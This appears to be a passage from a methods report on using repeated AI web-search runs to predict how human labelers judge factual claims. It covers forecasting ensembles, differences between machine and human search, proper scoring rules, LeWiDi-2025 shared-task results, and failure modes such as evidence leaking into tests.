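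Runs that use different sources can still give similar answers. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the ranked lists that ChatGPT gave when it repeated a task, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical lists. Pairs of lists from the same search query averaged 0.819 when they cited the same websites and 0.774 when they cited different ones. The websites made only a small difference, and the lists varied even when the websites were the same. This is another reason to record which facts each run found instead of counting web addresses.

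### What forecasting systems do with repeated searches

Some forecasting systems already combine repeated searches. The best documented is the AIA Forecaster, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built to estimate the probability of future events. Several agents research a question independently, and each chooses its next query based on what it has already read. The team says single runs are unstable partly because some agents miss a key piece of information, much as a labeler misses correction B.

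| Method | Brier score on 498 questions |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, adjusted away from 50 percent | 0.1076 |

On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement from averaging came from the first five forecasts. The team also added a supervisor agent that looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts and runs more searches to settle them. This lowered the score to 0.1125 before any adjustment.

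To predict the spread of human verdicts, a project should use the independent runs but leave out the supervisor. The supervisor pools the agents' evidence and corrects their mistakes, which helps when the goal is to find the truth. But labelers who search alone have no supervisor, so the 70 percent who miss correction B give their verdicts without it.

Adjusting predictions away from 50 percent can also make them less accurate. Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of each forecast by √3 because language models tend to be too cautious when forecasting events. The same step would turn a correct prediction of 69 percent for the governor's claim into 80 percent. A project can still use this method, known as Platt scaling, if it fits the multiplier to labelers' verdicts.

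### Whether machines search like people

The method assumes that an AI system finds each document about as often as people do. If the system is more thorough and finds correction B in 60 percent of runs, the prediction for "true" falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48 percent, which is 21 points too low.

The number of searches is a poor guide to thoroughness, since machines often run more searches than people but don't always find more. In *MERRIN* (2026), five undergraduates answered 50 questions that required evidence from noisy web pages, including non-text evidence. They averaged 2.9 searches and 2.9 page visits and got 71.4 percent right. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 9.1 searches and 3.5 visits but got only 40.1 percent right, often after repeating similar queries. Five students are a small sample, and the newer models that have replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better.

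How thoroughly a system searches also depends on the product and setting a project picks. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when several systems were given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT searched the web for 14 percent of them and Claude for 83 percent. Jiang and colleagues counted about one query per answer in one of ChatGPT's Instant versions and nearly 12 in a slower "Thinking" version, though the two sets of questions differed. A project can therefore try several limits on searching and keep the one whose runs most resemble its labelers' logs.

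The wording of people's queries is harder to match. In the two Instant versions that Jiang and colleagues studied most closely, ChatGPT never searched for the user's exact words. For more than two-thirds of the Chinese questions, it searched only in English. Such a system would seldom run into the data voids that people reach by pasting in a headline. A project could give the system queries from real search logs for some runs.

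The runs may also be more alike than people are. The evidence on sources is mixed, because ChatGPT's overlap of about 0.3 is close to the 0.29 for two trained annotators who checked the same medical claims, but the tasks were very different. Forecasts from different runs do seem more alike. Averaging ten AIA forecasts lowered the squared error by 0.0042. By the diversity prediction theorem, this equals the variance of the ten forecasts around their average, so their standard deviation was only about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation among labelers would be 38 points if everyone with only report A gave the governor's claim 92 percent and everyone with both documents gave it 8 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because questions about the future seldom have one decisive document and cautious models stay near 50 percent. Still, a project shouldn't assume that ten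 runs of one model vary as much as ten people.

Whether AI agents' choices are more or less varied than people's can depend on the setup. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared choices that people made with choices that AI agents made for them. On a measure of topical diversity, the agents' choices were slightly more varied than people's when the agents chose a whole batch without personal information, but much less varied when they had personal information and chose items one at a time.

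A system can match people's verdicts without searching the way they do. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents imitated particular shoppers who were using a shopping assistant. The agents matched the shoppers' decisions to buy or not with an F1 of 0.9, but the similarity between the agents' and shoppers' sequences of actions was only 0.11. A predictor that matches today's verdicts but searches differently may fail when the evidence changes.

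The project can use the logs from the test claims to compare, for each important document, the share of labelers who found it with the share of AI runs that did. If people find such documents about half as often as the AI runs do, a document that turns up in 60 percent of runs would get a 30 percent chance of being found in the search step. This correction needs regular updates because both the AI systems and people's habits change.

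### Scoring the predictions

A scoring rule is proper if a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. Logarithmic loss and squared error are both strictly proper. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the predictor gives "true" a 1 percent chance and the labeler says "true", the logarithmic loss is 4.6, about seven times the loss for a 50 percent prediction. The squared error is 0.98, about four times the error for a 50 percent prediction. Logarithmic loss therefore suits projects where rare verdicts matter, but a few careless labelers can dominate the result.

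A project should also check the predictor's calibration against labelers' verdicts rather than the truth, which requires only one verdict per claim. With 300 test verdicts sorted by prediction into five equal groups, the share of "true" verdicts in each group has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish between claims, since one that always predicts the overall share of "true" verdicts is perfectly calibrated.

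Comparing predicted and observed distributions directly creates a problem when few labelers judged each claim. Suppose five labelers judge the governor's claim and the predictor correctly answers 69 percent. The observed share can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, so the predictor will appear to be wrong every time. Its average squared distance from the observed share is 0.214/5 = 0.043. To remove this bias, the project can use:

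(q − s)² − v/m

Here s is the observed share, m is the number of labelers, and v is m/(m − 1) times the variance among their verdicts. The result can be negative for a single claim, but it averages zero for a perfect predictor.

Other distances need a different correction. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured the distance between samples from the same source and subtracted it from the distance between samples from different sources. On one set of science questions, with 20 responses per item, the same-source distance was 0.011 and the different-source distance was 0.188, which left 0.177. The samples were language model responses, but a project could do the same with two random halves of its labelers. The correction would matter much more with five labelers than with 20 responses.

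Other measures of disagreement have the same small-sample bias as the variance. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) shows that calculating ambiguity directly from the observed shares never overestimates it on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* estimates that, with three labels per item, entropy (a measure of spread) comes out about 1 bit too low when people effectively choose among five to ten labels. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so the error can be as large as the disagreement the project is meant to measure.

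### Results from the 2025 shared task

The largest recent test of such predictors is the Learning with Disagreements competition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams predicted how people had labeled short texts. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each text, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

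The simplest competitive method was a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data. The table compares its score with the best system's score on each dataset. A score of zero is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Annotators in total | Baseline's distance | Best system's distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 19% |
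| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 36% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 61% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 70% |

The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. The winner gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, as did the runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal, while information about traits such as age and gender made almost no difference.

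The gains were much larger on the two datasets where the same four people had labeled everything. A system can learn four people's habits well, but those datasets also included the annotators' written explanations, which several teams used, so the number of annotators may not be the only reason for the larger gains. Predicting individuals was hardest on the irony dataset, where only the winner did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label. None of the annotators did any research, so the competition shows how well systems predict differences in interpretation, but not how well they predict who finds a correction.

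The scoring raises a further doubt, because the measure used for irony in 2025 can favor an incorrect prediction. An earlier edition, reported in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), ranked systems by cross-entropy, which is logarithmic loss averaged over people's answers. The 2025 organizers replaced it because of what they describe as counterintuitive properties. For irony, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. This distance is easy to interpret, but it isn't proper when the observed shares come from a few people. With five labelers on the governor's claim, the correct prediction of 69 percent gives an average distance of 0.349, while an exaggerated 80 percent gives a lower and therefore better 0.345.

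Even the best possible score on that claim is therefore far from zero. The irony dataset had about five annotators per item, so sampling error may account for a large part of the winning score of 0.422. Researchers who want honest probabilities should choose their model by logarithmic loss or squared error, and report the Manhattan distance only as a descriptive measure.

### How such predictors fail

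A predictor that has learned nothing may answer close to 50 percent for every claim, which gives a squared error very close to 0.25 when verdicts are true or false. Label smoothing, a common technique that blends each training label with an even split, can't solve this. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that a model can't learn which items are ambiguous if its training treats them all as ambiguous. The project should compare every predictor with one that always gives the overall share of each verdict, and should check that claims with predictions near 50 percent divide labelers more than other claims do.

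Some predictors learn the habits of particular labelers instead of learning about the claims. If one skeptic checked most of the claims about jobs, a predictor might learn to predict "false" for any claim about jobs. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every labeler in their test data had also appeared in the training data, so their competition could not show how well the systems handle new labelers. To test this, a project should keep all the verdicts of some labelers out of training and test the predictor on them. A much worse score for these labelers than for familiar ones is a sign that the predictor has learned individual habits. It may still be useful if the project will always employ the same labelers.

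Evidence published after the labelers did their research can leak into a test. Suppose labelers checked the governor's claim in January, before correction B was published, and 90 percent called it true. If the project runs its AI searches in June and every run finds the correction, the predictor will output 20 percent. It will look like a bad predictor of the January verdicts only because the searches found a document that the labelers couldn't have seen. A leak can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is, if a search finds a page that reports the labelers' conclusions.

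Limiting searches by date doesn't fully prevent leaks of later information, because websites update old pages and search engines often get the dates wrong. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of their search results revealed something from after the cutoff. They used a language model to look for leaks, and a manual check of 502 results showed that it caught 16 of the 25 leaks among them. Removing everything it flagged barely changed their score, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. As a stronger check, they forecast events that had not happened yet. The equivalent for researched judgments is to record the predictions before any labeler starts work. A predictor that does much better on old claims than on new ones has probably benefited from a leak.

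The web can also change between labeling and testing. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined queries that people had searched for repeatedly. When two successive searches both produced an AI summary, the summaries cited exactly the same pages only 0.24 percent of the time. Such figures can exaggerate real change. *Don't Measure Once* found about as little overlap within a day as between days. To detect real change, a project should check whether runs from different months overlap less than runs from the same day.

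If the web has changed, new verdicts on the affected claims will tend to differ from the predictions in one direction, while labelers with any given evidence set will still judge as they did before. A few new source logs can confirm the change. With 20 logs on the governor's claim, the share of labelers who find correction B has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise from 30 to 80 percent. The project can then update the search step and keep the reading step.
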